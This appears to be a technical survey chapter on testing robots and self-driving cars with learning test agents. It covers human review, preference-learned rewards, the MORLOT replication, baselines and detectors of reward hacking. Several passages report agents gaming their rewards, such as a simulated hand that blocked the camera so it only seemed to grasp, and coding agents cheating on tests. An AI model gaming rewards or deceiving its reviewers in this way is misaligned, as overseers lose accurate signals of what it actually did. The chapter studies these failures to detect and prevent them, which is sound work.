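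The simulators disagree here because they assume different road conditions, and either may be right on a given day. Before dismissing the failure, testers should compare quantities such as reaction time, braking and closest distance. If the disagreement comes from grip, they can measure the real car's braking and rerun both simulations with that value.

The second simulator may also not model what caused the failure. A simple simulator that gives the controller every object's exact position cannot reproduce a crash caused by a missed detection. A pass in that simulator is not evidence that the first simulator caused the crash, so testers should replay the crash in another simulator that models the sensor.

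### Reproducing failures on hardware

Hardware tests can show whether the real system fails, but they cost more and can injure people. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 publications on robot testing and counted 43 that focused on simulation and 13 on real-world tests. The gap between simulated and real behavior also affects robots other than cars. *SensoDat* (2024) reports that drones behaved differently in simulated and real tests, and also from one simulated run to the next.

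*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of navigation software for ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot. An evolutionary search moved and resized obstacles in the Gazebo simulator to make the robot fail. One experimental navigation program completed 40.3% of the missions generated against it, and another completed 71.2% of the same missions. The manufacturer's engineers then used the search tool for six months and found it helpful for locating weaknesses. These success rates compare two programs in one simulator, so they don't show how often the physical robot would fail.

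Feng and colleagues came closer to checking a learning tester on hardware when they ran a real car among virtual vehicles on a test track, although they did not aim to reproduce individual simulated failures. Crashes with virtual vehicles are harmless, but part of the sensing is still simulated, so this set-up can't confirm a failure caused by a real camera or laser scanner.

Testers can choose a few failures from each failure mode to repeat on hardware, including some on which the simulators disagreed. For a mobile robot, they can replace the person with a soft dummy and lower the speed. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, which may remove the failure, so they should first check that it still occurs in simulation at the lower speed. If the robot then passes on hardware, testers should measure its starting position, delays and braking, put those values into the simulator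 and run the simulation again. If the simulated robot still crashes, that points to an error elsewhere in the simulator, which they should fix before training the test agent further.

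## Human review of generated tests

A person can often tell from a short recording whether anyone would behave the way a generated test requires. Checks on physics and timing do not assess this, so a failure that recurs in every simulator can still be worthless if it depends on someone sprinting backwards into the robot's path.

### Three uses of human judgement

After training, human reviewers can watch the failures and label or discard the useless ones. The test agent never receives their verdicts, so a wrong verdict affects only one test, or at most one group of similar tests.

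People can also correct the reward after watching what the agent does. Huck and colleagues did something close to this when they added a rule against the stop-and-restart loop in the factory simulation. A mistake in such a rule affects every later episode, but other engineers can read the rule and dispute it.

The most ambitious use of human review is to train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two episodes people would prefer. The agent receives this prediction as its reward. Testers no longer need a formula for "plausible", but the agent can earn reward from any episode that the network or the human reviewers wrongly approve.

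### Which episodes to show

Reviewers can watch only a small part of a training run. In the factory study, 20,000 episodes of up to 30 seconds each would take up to 167 hours to watch at normal speed. A workable sample combines the highest-reward episodes, a random selection, and examples from the newest groups of failures.

Reviewing the highest-reward episodes first is the quickest way to find reward hacking that yields high reward. Suppose a reward-hacking loop occurs in 1% of 20,000 episodes and yields more reward than any crash. The 200 highest-reward episodes would all contain the loop, so a reviewer would see it in the first recording. A random sample of 30 episodes would have only a 26% chance of including it.

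Random episodes reveal problems that are common but earn only a moderate reward. A behaviour that occurs in 10% of episodes appears in a random sample of 30 about 96% of the time. Only the random part of the sample can be used to estimate how common a problem is. If reviewers watch 60 random episodes and see no impossible movement, it probably occurs in fewer than 5% of episodes. Testers should draw these episodes from recent training, because the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

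The remaining examples come from clustering, with one or two taken from each new group so that a thousand versions of the same crash don't crowd out a new one. The sample should also include a few crashes that the automatic validity rule rejected.

### What to ask

A single question such as "Is this a good test?" mixes several judgements that call for different repairs.

| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
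|---|---|
| Is this physically possible? | Fix the simulator or the limits on the agent's actions |
| Would a person plausibly do this? | Check the model of human behaviour and lower the test's priority |
| Could a competent driver or controller have avoided it? | Replay it with a reference driver, then check the validity rule |
| Is its cause new? | Add it to an existing group of failures |

Reviewers also need a "cannot tell" option, and they should answer before they see the reward or the automatic verdict, which might sway them.

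An experiment on image classifiers shows why reviewers should judge separately whether a generated test is valid and whether its expected label still holds. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people what they saw in images from five programs designed to make classifiers fail. One program, Sinvad, started from house numbers that showed a five. Where two assessors agreed on whether an image was valid, they recognised a digit in 90% of Sinvad's images. But only 9% of the valid images still counted as a five. In most of the rest, the classifier's supposed error may have been a correct answer.

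A reviewer who checked only whether the images were valid would have accepted nearly all of these tests. The equivalent in robot testing is a plausible crash that the robot could not have prevented.

### How the view affects the verdict

In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rate the safety of simulated drives from 1 to 5. The participants watched on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, both from outside the car and from the driver's seat. A separate automatic rule failed any test in which the car left its lane.

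Participants broadly agreed with the rule, rating the passing tests as safer. But the rule treats all lane departures alike, whereas participants rated them as much less safe when there were obstacles. When the car stayed in its lane, obstacles made no significant difference to the ratings. The rule can also pass drives that most people would fail, as in the paper's example of a car that stays in its lane while running a red light.

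The ratings also depended on things other than the car's driving. Participants felt safer when they could control the car's speed, although they still couldn't steer. Those aged 18 to 30 rated the simulations as 17% more realistic than older participants did. The headset made no significant difference to the safety ratings, so ordinary screens are probably good enough for most reviews. (The paper describes the direction of the small difference in two opposite ways.)

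These results have limits. Most participants came from academic computer science. The drives with speed control also came after those without it, so practice may have affected the ratings. The main statistical test treats ratings as independent even though each person gave several, so the differences probably look more certain than they are.

Birchler and colleagues sorted the participants' comments on realism into categories. The largest, with 46 comments, concerned the look and design of things in the simulation, such as the landscape and the cars. Only 27 comments concerned physical movement, and 10 concerned traffic rules or common sense. Reviewers asked to judge "realism" may therefore judge the graphics. Asking "Would a pedestrian move like this?" directs their attention to what the test agent controls.

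Each recording should come with a view from above, a view from the robot or car, and a plot of speed and distance. Engineers testing the ANYmal inspection robot used plots that showed the robot's path at the width of its body and its smallest distance to an obstacle. Khatiri and colleagues describe these plots as key to diagnosing failures quickly.

### Settling disagreement

Two reviewers per episode, with a third for disputes, is a reasonable default. If each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, two reviewers will disagree on 32% of episodes. Having a third settle those disputes lowers the error rate from 20% to about 10% and requires 2.3 reviews per episode on average. The extra reviewers help much less if all three watch the same misleading recording, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

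Riccio and Tonella measured how often two people agree on whether a generated image is valid. They recruited 220 assessors online, showed each image to two of them, and accepted answers only from people who passed a check with an obvious answer. Depending on the generator, the pairs agreed on 93% to 99% of handwritten digits and 68% to 76% of house numbers. For larger photographs, they agreed on 100% of the images from three generators and 50% of those from the fourth.

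Raw agreement can be flattering. If two reviewers each accept 90% of tests without looking, they still agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_e=0.82$, an observed agreement of 0.91 gives a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

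Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two reviewers disagreed. That was reasonable for comparing generators, but safety testers should keep disputed cases. Reviewers may disagree about an odd event because only one of them has seen it happen. A worker might walk backwards across an aisle while guiding a lorry, or crouch behind a robot to pick up a bolt, and someone who has never worked in a warehouse could dismiss both as unrealistic.

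To keep reviewers from discarding real hazards, testers can require a reason for every rejection. A reviewer who calls an episode impossible must name the physical limit it breaks, which a program can then check. An episode that merely seems implausible stays on file with a lower priority. If reviewers disagree about a fact, such as whether the pedestrian stopped, testers can settle it from the simulator's record instead of asking a third person.

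### Turning a review into a better reward

After reviewers spot a bad behaviour, testers can write a program to count how often it occurs across all episodes. They then change the reward and retrain the agent. Reviewers watch new recordings because an agent that can no longer exploit one loophole may find another.

Because each old recording now has a human verdict, testers can also check every new version of the reward against it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *HolidayFactory 1.0*, a system for building and scoring simulated factory tasks, with scripted robot movements whose correct verdicts they had fixed in advance. The replays exposed a rule that counted normal carrying as a violation whenever an object dipped back into its starting area. After the researchers made that area shallower and required objects to stay in it longer before counting a violation, all 32 scripted runs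 received the correct verdict.

People should also decide what they want before anyone writes the success criteria. In another experiment from *HolidayFactory 1.0*, four language models wrote criteria for moving a tote, a plastic storage box, onto a conveyor. Automatic feedback on criteria that failed to run properly raised the number accepted from 6 of 12 to all 12, but corrected none of the 21 wrong verdicts that the criteria gave on recorded runs. When the models first asked what counted as finished and how far the tote could tilt, the criteria that ran made no errors on the same recordings.

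The answers came from another language model that had a description of the intended task, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would answer. It covered only one task with 15 recordings, but it shows that a rule can pass every technical check and still measure the wrong thing.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

Many people find it easier to say which of two episodes is more plausible than to give each one a score. A common way to turn such comparisons into a reward is to assume that

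$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards that the network assigns to the two episodes. If nine out of ten reviewers prefer episode A, the network should learn to score it about 2.2 points higher. Equal scores predict an even split.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, trained a generator of dangerous traffic, SAGE, on comparisons. But the comparisons came from a formula, not from people. For each traffic scene, the generator proposes a group of trajectories for another vehicle. Any trajectory that respects the map beats any that doesn't. Among those that do, the program prefers the higher value of

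$$w_{\text{adv}}\,R_{\text{adv}}-w_{\text{real}}\,P_{\text{real}}$$

where $R_{\text{adv}}$ measures the danger to the tested car, $P_{\text{real}}$ penalises unrealistic driving, and the weights set the balance between them. If five of eight trajectories respect the map, the group yields up to 15 comparisons of the first kind and 10 of the second. The method then adjusts the generator directly to favour the winners, without a separate reward model.

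The researchers trained one network to favour danger and another to favour realism, then blended their parameters, which lets users choose how aggressive the traffic is without retraining. The table compares the most aggressive setting with a rule-based generator and two earlier methods, CAT and AdvTrajOpt. The tested car replays a recorded drive and cannot react. Lower is better in every column except the first.

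| Generator | Successful attacks | Behaviour penalty | Line-crossing penalty | Difference from recorded acceleration | Difference from recorded speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 76.2% | 1.43 | 1.08 | 2.10 | 8.09 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 8.94 | 9.08 | 1.56 | 7.23 |
| AdvTrajOpt | 70.5% | 4.50 | 10.16 | 1.75 | 6.18 |
| Rule-based | 100% | 2.80 | 7.72 | 2.08 | 8.55 |

SAGE's penalties are much lower, but this result is partly circular because its training formula includes a realism penalty and its comparisons favour trajectories that respect the map. SAGE does worse than CAT and AdvTrajOpt in the last two columns, which compare generated driving with recorded driving. Nie and colleagues suggest that SAGE finds rare but coherent behaviour, but it may simply be less realistic in these respects. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations.

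Putting the map rule first prevented one kind of reward hacking. Without a map constraint, the generator learned to take shortcuts off the road. With the rule, close to 90% of its trajectories followed the map.

Comparisons computed from a formula can make training more efficient, but if the formula undervalues a real hazard, every comparison will too. Human comparisons could supply the missing information. Nie and colleagues cite one generator trained on human comparisons, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), but it was designed to produce realistic traffic rather than to find failures.

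### When approval becomes the reward

An agent trained on human approval can learn to appear successful without doing the task. The best-known example accompanied *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between short video clips. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added visual cues that helped people judge depth.

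A test agent could exploit human reviewers through movements too small for them to notice. Suppose reviewers watch a 50 m stretch of road from above in a video 1,000 pixels wide. A pedestrian who jumps 10 cm sideways between two frames moves only two pixels, which nobody will notice. If such jumps help cause crashes, the agent earns approval for impossible movement. Testers should therefore enforce physical limits in code and have reviewers judge only whether the behavior is plausible.

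Reviewers' prejudices also do more damage once they become part of the reward. If a reviewer filtering finished tests rejects one because it shows a worker walking backwards, testers lose only that test. But if a reward model reproduces the same prejudice, the agent learns to avoid every hazard of that kind, and testers have no recording to reconsider.

A second group of reviewers, whose verdicts are not used to compute the reward, can help detect both problems. They should see different camera views and plots of speed and distance. If their approval falls while the agent's reward keeps rising, the agent is probably exploiting the reward model, and testers should stop the run and collect new comparisons.

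### Models as substitute reviewers

Automatic judges can assess far more episodes than people can, but the evidence for trusting them is mixed. Riccio and Tonella compared human verdicts with those of two programs that flag images unlike a classifier's training data. The programs' verdicts matched the human ones 78% of the time on average, which the researchers call a good match. But people accepted most images, so a program that accepted every image would have matched them about 88% of the time, averaged the same way.

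Of the 95 images that people judged invalid, one program rejected 40 and the other rejected 29. Most of these were house-number images from one generator. Both programs rejected almost all of that generator's house-number images, including 46 that people could recognise.

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can judge whole robot runs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* tested four of them on 36 simulated runs in which a robot unloaded totes, using 48 frames per run. It compared their verdicts with the simulator's exact record, not with human judgement. Each model wrongly passed 25% to 29% of the 28 failed runs, and three accepted an upside-down tote.

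Adding more judges would have helped little, because the models made largely the same mistakes. All four passed the same six failed runs. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been expected to pass only about 0.2 of the failed runs. A majority vote would still have passed eight failed runs.

Language models also disagreed about whether a generated factory scene suited its task. One judge accepted a toy yellow cylinder as a metal workpiece because the shape was right, and two others rejected it. With one planning model, 7 out of 10 runs ended in an accepted scene when the same model was the judge, and 3 out of 10 did in a separate set of runs with a different judge. The judges worked from catalogue descriptions instead of pictures, so they could miss a teapot used in place of a vice.

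In a further analysis, three models scored the scenes from 1 to 5, each in the role of a process engineer, an evaluation researcher and a hostile quality reviewer. The models agreed only modestly, and most scores fell within a narrow range. The researchers had no independent human audit of the accepted scenes, so they could not tell which scores were right when the models disagreed.

People can sometimes review the material a model uses to generate tests, rather than every test. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, used a vision-language model to generate human behaviour around a PAL Robotics warehouse robot. A person checks the model's description of the building, which testers can reuse for later tests there. The model then writes each worker's tasks and route, and checks them itself. The human check takes little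 effort, but if the model is wrong about how warehouse workers behave, it may repeat the mistake when it checks its own scenario.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* proposes using disagreement between automatic judges to choose which runs people label. In the tote experiment, the four judges disagreed on 4 of the 36 runs. Labelling those four runs would have corrected two of the eight errors in the majority vote and left the six that all the judges shared. Testers therefore also need people to label a random sample of the runs on which the judges agree.

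### Experience at a robot manufacturer

The most detailed account of engineers working with generated robot tests comes from the makers of ANYmal, who used an evolutionary search instead of a learning agent. During a three-month pilot, the engineers reviewed the results and asked for changes. Khatiri and colleagues then separated runs that ended in a safety stop from runs that timed out, and changed the search to vary the robot's starting position as well as the obstacles. The engineers' feedback was used to correct the search, but nobody measured the effect of each change.

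Eight engineers who had used the tool regularly for six months rated its tests an average of 4.3 out of 5 for realism and relevance in a survey. (The paper's summary gives 4.5, but elsewhere in the text that is the score for how little they worried about the gap between simulation and reality.) All eight called the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, and half found its tests more challenging than their usual manual ones. When the tests started from a failure already seen on a real robot, the engineers rated them 4.4 for checking a repair but only 3.3 for finding the cause.

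The eight respondents gave opinions about the tool but did not assess individual tests. Only three had used it directly or regularly. The other five knew it from presentations and discussions, and all eight watched a 14-minute video about the project before answering. There was no control group. One engineer had never seen a failure that the search had not already found, but field tests of the released software exposed two new types of failure, and the team then asked for simulated tests that targeted them.

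None of these studies on human and automatic reviewers compared the same test agent trained with and without review, so they provide no controlled evidence that human review reduces reward hacking in learning-based robot testing.

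## Checking whether a mitigation worked

To check whether a mitigation works, testers have to run the same test agent with and without it and compare what each version finds. Small differences in the set-up can decide the result. The best-documented example is MORLOT, a reinforcement-learning tester for self-driving cars that seemed far better than random testing until a second team examined how each method counted collisions.

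### MORLOT's apparent win

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) used the CARLA simulator to test TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car using camera and laser-scanner data. The test agent, MORLOT, controlled the vehicle ahead, a pedestrian, the weather and the lighting. It tried to make the car break as many of six requirements as possible: keep to the lane, avoid the vehicle ahead, avoid the pedestrian, avoid fixed objects such as traffic signs, arrive on time, and obey traffic rules.

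MORLOT used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each state. It kept a separate table for each requirement and, at each step, used the one for whichever requirement not yet violated currently offered the highest reward. For every requirement except the traffic rules, the reward was one million for a violation and otherwise one divided by the remaining distance to a violation.

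Ul Haq and colleagues tested each method in ten four-hour runs each on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. MORLOT broke significantly more requirements than random testing or either of two evolutionary searches. It made the car hit the vehicle ahead in all ten runs on the straight road, all ten on the left turn and two on the right turn. The other three methods caused no such collisions in 90 runs. The researchers concluded that only MORLOT could steer the vehicle ahead well enough to cause one.

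### The collision detector

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the original code and found an initially undocumented setting, "RL", that changed how the program detected violations. The setting was on by default, which made random testing rely only on the distances between objects. When it was off, random testing used the simulator's collision and lane sensors.

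In most collisions that the sensors detected, the measured distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the distance check missed them. MORLOT also ran with the setting on, but its code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor detected a collision. The program therefore counted MORLOT's collisions but missed most of those that random testing caused.

The replication ran MORLOT and both versions of random testing 20 times on each route, again for four hours per run. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

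| Route | MORLOT | Random testing with sensors | Random testing with distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

The distance-only version reproduced the original result. With the sensors on, random testing was statistically indistinguishable from MORLOT on all three routes, both in how many requirements it broke and how quickly. On the left turn, the corrected detector raised random testing's count of collisions with the vehicle ahead from 0 to 9.2 per run, compared with 9.6 for MORLOT. With only twenty runs, a small advantage for MORLOT could still go undetected, but one as large as the original paper reported is unlikely.

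### Why MORLOT learned so little

The original paper describes a state with positions on a 10 × 10 grid and speeds rounded to one decimal place. Giamattei and colleagues found that the code instead joined the unrounded values of 19 variables into a single label. Q-learning stores what it learns in a table under each state's label. The table gained a new row at almost every step, so MORLOT rarely returned to the same state and could rarely reuse what it had learned. Rounding would have helped, but the weather, fog and light settings alone allow about 100,000 combinations (41 × 41 × 61).

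The agent also learned nothing from some of the rewards. The reward for making the car miss its destination started at its maximum and fell as the car drove along the route. Unless the vehicle ahead stopped and blocked the way, this happened whatever the agent did, so the agent could not tell which of its actions delayed the car.

The reward for hitting fixed objects did more harm. No method caused such a collision in any run, yet this reward averaged 6.8 points per step. Only the rewards for the vehicle ahead (12.1) and the pedestrian (9.0) averaged higher. The fixed-object reward was probably high because a car on an ordinary street is always passing signs and traffic lights. Once MORLOT had broken the easier requirements, this reward was usually the highest one left, and the agent used the rest of its budget on a goal it could almost never reach.

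### Replacing the table with a neural network

Giamattei and colleagues then tried to repair the agent. They kept only the reward for hitting the vehicle ahead and replaced the table with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the value of each action and can treat similar states alike. They compared the new agent with random testing and with Q-learning on the same single reward, using the corrected detector and 20 four-hour runs per route.

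The deep Q-network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn. Q-learning matched random testing on every route.

The reward for closeness explains much of the difference between the two turns. On both, the agent learned to steer the vehicle ahead so that it came closer to the tested car. The right-turn route begins with a long straight stretch with obstacles on its right-hand side. Steering towards them brought the vehicle closer to the tested car and also crashed it into an obstacle. The crash left the vehicle's tail sticking out into the lane, where the tested car hit it. The agent earned points for closeness along the way and the million points at the end.

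On the left turn, the bend comes soon after the start, and an obstacle stands straight ahead of the vehicle's starting position. Under random testing, the vehicle often hit that obstacle. Only 4 of the 17 actions affected its speed or steering, each by a small amount, and random choices tended to cancel out, so it mostly drove straight. After hitting the obstacle, the vehicle blocked the lane and the tested car ran into it. The deep Q-network steered the vehicle, which earned more reward for closeness but avoided the obstacle, and hitting the obstacle would have led to a collision with the tested car.

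Even a million points for a collision may not prevent this. Ul Haq and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, at which a million points 131 steps away is worth about 1 point now, while earning 12 points at every step is worth about 120. A run can last 2,500 steps, so a distant collision would count for almost nothing during most of it. The deep Q-network may have used a different discount factor, but the calculation shows why testers cannot judge a crash reward by its size alone.

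The doubled collision count is also less impressive than it seems. In the collisions on all three routes, TransFuser hit a vehicle that had stopped partly in the lane ahead, so these are close to a single failure mode. The study did not check how many of these collisions a competent driver could have avoided.

### Plotting reward and valid failures separately

A training curve that shows only the reward would have made the left turn look like a success. Testers should plot the number of valid failures beside it, on the same time axis. The deep Q-network's results show how the two can come apart:

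| Route | Distance between the vehicles during training | Collisions compared with random testing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Fell | About twice as many | Getting closer led to collisions |
| Left turn | Fell | Fewer | Getting closer replaced collisions |
| Straight road | Much the same as in random testing | About twice as many | The collision reward guided the agent |

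Plotting each part of the reward separately helps, because a curve of the total would jump at each collision and hide any drift towards near misses. In this set-up, one collision earns as much as 10,000 steps at the highest closeness reward of 100.

When reward rises but the number of valid failures does not, testers should watch the highest-reward episodes from that stage of training. In the left-turn scenario, these would probably have shown the vehicle ahead steering back towards the tested car. Longer runtimes can also be a warning, as in the factory study, but they also have other causes.

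### Giving the baseline a fair chance

A random baseline needs the same failure detector, action limits and budget as the learning agent. Testers can check the detector by running a few known collisions through the code for both methods before the comparison. In MORLOT's case, a single recorded collision with the vehicle ahead would probably have exposed the problem.

Equal action limits don't always make the comparison with a random baseline fair. If the baseline picks a new small steering change at every step, the changes mostly cancel out, as on the left turn. Testers can add a second baseline that also picks actions at random but holds each one for about a second. If the learning agent beats only the first baseline, its advantage may come from holding a course rather than from what it learned about the tested car.

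How a comparison defines "the same budget" can change how the testing methods rank. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five *fuzzers*, programs that look for failures by generating or altering starting conditions, and gave each method 12 hours. The systems under test were trained by reinforcement learning, but most of the fuzzers were not. The table shows results for three of the methods on a simulated two-legged walking robot.

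| Method | Tests run | Valid failures | Failures per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 |

Random testing found more failures than QDFuzz in the same time because it ran more than three times as many tests. QDFuzz found three times as many failures per test. Computing time is the fairer budget when the simulator is fast and the method's own calculations take most of the time. The number of tests matters more with a slow simulator or a physical robot. In either case, the budget should include the learning agent's training.

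The pilot study *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) compared a deep Q-network with random testing under equal evaluation budgets. The deep Q-network reached at least one state worth reviewing in 99.83% of its evaluation episodes, against 5.17% for random testing. The study used five seeds and judged the states with an indicator separate from the reward, which is good practice. However, the comparison does not count the agent's training episodes, and the states still need to be checked to confirm that they are valid failures.

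### Repeating runs

Learning agents that differ only in their random seed can get very different results. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, MDPFuzz found an average of 291 valid failures in a simulated car, with a standard deviation of about 160 over five runs. The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from roughly 90 to 490. Random testing averaged 157 with little variation, so we can't tell from the results for this car alone which method is better.

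The choice of statistical test also limits what a few runs can show. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares results in pairs. With five pairs, its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.0625, even if one method wins every time. Ten to twenty runs per method, as in the two MORLOT studies, are a more useful minimum where the simulator allows it. Testers should report every run, since an average can hide one in which the agent found nothing.

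### Changing one thing at a time

An *ablation* removes one part of a method and leaves the rest alone. The work on MORLOT comes close to a complete one:

| | Rewards for all six requirements | Reward for one requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Same as random testing | Same as random testing |
| Deep Q-network | Not tried | Better on two routes, worse on one |

Simplifying the reward did not help Q-learning, so the simpler reward cannot by itself explain the improvement seen with the deep Q-network. The deep Q-network was not tested with the original reward, so we don't know whether it needed the simpler one. Without the Q-learning runs that used the simpler, single reward, readers might have credited the whole improvement to the change of reward.

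An ablated version should also skip the computation for the part it removes. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) examined the original version of MDPFuzz, which favours tests that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. Its developers had reported that this guidance found more faults. In the published code, the version without guidance existed for only one of the four systems, and it still calculated the guidance before ignoring it. The wasted time puts that version at a disadvantage in a comparison with a fixed time limit.

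The replication rebuilt both versions, added random testing, and extended the comparison to seven systems. In most cases the simpler version found more faults. The published code had other bugs. In one test system, for example, the program was supposed to store starting positions but instead stored the final positions of finished runs. Nobody can be sure which of these bugs affected the original results, which is a good reason to publish the baseline's code along with the method's.

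The cleanest comparison for testing reward misspecification changes only the reward and keeps the learning algorithm, network, action limits, simulator and number of episodes the same. If testers want to add a validity rule and a diversity bonus, they need four versions: neither, each alone, and both.

### Scoring with a different rule

The score should come from a rule that the agent did not train on, such as the reference drivers that CARS used to sort its crashes. Kang and colleagues similarly gave each failed test to a second, independently trained controller and counted the failure only if that controller succeeded. A success by the second controller shows that the task was possible, but this method discards any weakness that both controllers share.

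Testers should choose the main measure before they see the results. Different measures can favour different agents, so a team that chooses afterwards could present either agent as better. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared two test agents that each pursued a pair of goals, such as a short time to collision and an uncomfortable ride. One agent added the two rewards together with equal weights. The other kept them separate and learned to act under many different weightings. On six simulated roads, the agent with separate rewards tended to produce more violations, while the one with a combined reward produced more severe ones.

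### An invented audit

Suppose a team tests a delivery robot with two versions of a test agent, each for 10,000 simulated runs. The old version is rewarded for every crash, and the new one only for valid failures. The team then checks every crash using a reference controller and reviewers who don't know which version produced it. It groups the valid failures from both versions into failure modes using the same rule. The figures in this example are invented.

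| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 200 | 90 |
| Share that are valid | 20% | 80% |
| Valid failures | 40 | 72 |
| Failure modes | 3 | 9 |
| Crashes to review per valid failure | 5 | 1.25 |

The new reward produces more valid failures than the old one (72 against 40), but fewer crashes overall (90 against 200), so it would look worse if judged by crash count alone. It also exposes three times as many failure modes and wastes far less of the engineers' time.

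The team should still rerun both versions with other seeds, since one lucky run could produce a gap this large. It should also compare the lists of failure modes. If one of the old version's three modes is missing from the new version's nine, the new reward may be discouraging the agent from finding a real hazard.

In the comparison of fuzzers, MDPFuzz found almost twice as many valid failures on the simulated car as random testing did, but its failures were less varied. They fell into 2.0 behaviour groups on average, against 6.2 for random testing. Two is probably the lowest score the grouping method can give, so MDPFuzz may have found the same kind of failure many times.

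### Automatic detectors of reward hacking

Programs that flag suspicious episodes could do part of this checking. The largest study of them outside language models is *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). It combined six detectors and ran them on 15,247 episodes from Atari games, simulated walking robots, grid mazes and purpose-built tasks.

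Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found reward hacking in 459 (21.3%). The combined detectors caught about 375 of these, a *recall* of 81.7%, and raised about 100 false alarms. Their *precision*, the share of flagged episodes that really contained hacking, was 78.4%. The researchers held out whole combinations of task and algorithm for testing, but they chose the detectors' thresholds by cross-validation on the same labelled set, so the figures may still be somewhat optimistic.

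Precision would fall sharply where hacking is rarer. The results imply that the detectors flag about 6% of honest episodes. If only 1% of 10,000 episodes contained hacking, the detectors would flag about 82 of those 100 episodes and about 600 honest ones, so roughly seven out of eight alarms would be false.

The two detectors that contributed most are difficult to apply to robot testing because they need a program that can measure the true objective, which they compare with the agent's reward. Testers who could easily compute that objective for every episode would use it as the reward. The detectors become practical when testers can measure the objective for a sample of episodes but not for all of them, for example by replaying one crash in twenty with a reference driver. A falling correlation between reward and valid failures in that sample would then be a useful warning sign.

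Other detectors look for unusual behaviour, such as strange sequences of actions or scores far above the normal range, but a test agent is supposed to produce unusual events. In the factory study, any collision earned far more than a near miss, so the first collision would look like an exploit, while an agent that hovered from early in training would look normal. Shihab and colleagues did not try their detectors on test agents, and their simulated robot-control task involved a robot that traded precision for speed.

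In their controlled experiments, frequent rewards led to less hacking than rare ones, but a reward's agreement with the true objective mattered more than its frequency. The result therefore doesn't justify adding a distance reward that doesn't lead to valid failures, such as the frequent rewards for closeness that misled the agent on the left turn.

Work on language models shows how detectors can make mistakes. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares ways to catch coding agents that cheat on programming tests. Hidden tests caught some cheating but also flagged honest solutions that failed them. Some agents cheated and still failed the visible tests, so searching only successful runs would have missed them. This is another reason to include random episodes when reviewing a test agent.

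*RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 examples from eleven public datasets to test whether a detector stays accurate across sources. Robot testers would need to check this for a detector tuned on one robot or simulator. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in a task so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent used one. Testers could do the same by adding a spot in a simulated factory where the agent earns reward for standing still. If a detector fails to flag an agent that stays there, it is not ready to be used for finding unknown loopholes.

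### When a campaign finds no failures

If 3,000 randomly sampled runs contain no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This holds only for the simulated conditions they sampled from, and only if the failure detector works. The calculation doesn't apply to a learning agent's runs without importance weights, because the agent selects runs by their reward. Ten thousand episodes in which the agent hovers at a safe distance provide little more evidence than one such episode.

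A test that records no failures can be badly misleading. In the original MORLOT experiment, random testing ran for 120 hours in total and recorded no collisions with the vehicle ahead, but at the rates in the replication, it should have caused about 110.

Even with a working detector, a test run can miss a real weakness. On the right turn, random testing with sensors caused 0.45 such collisions per four-hour run. If they occur independently, a single run has about a 64% chance of finding none, although the deep Q-network showed that the weakness existed. Different methods also search different conditions. Kang and colleagues found almost no overlap between the starting conditions from which their six methods produced failures.

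Retesting a repaired controller only with the method that found its failures can make the repair look more successful than it was. In one experiment, the researchers retrained the walking robot's controller on failures found by QDFuzz and then tested it again. QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer failures than before the repair, but random testing found 15% more and MDPFuzz found 31% more.

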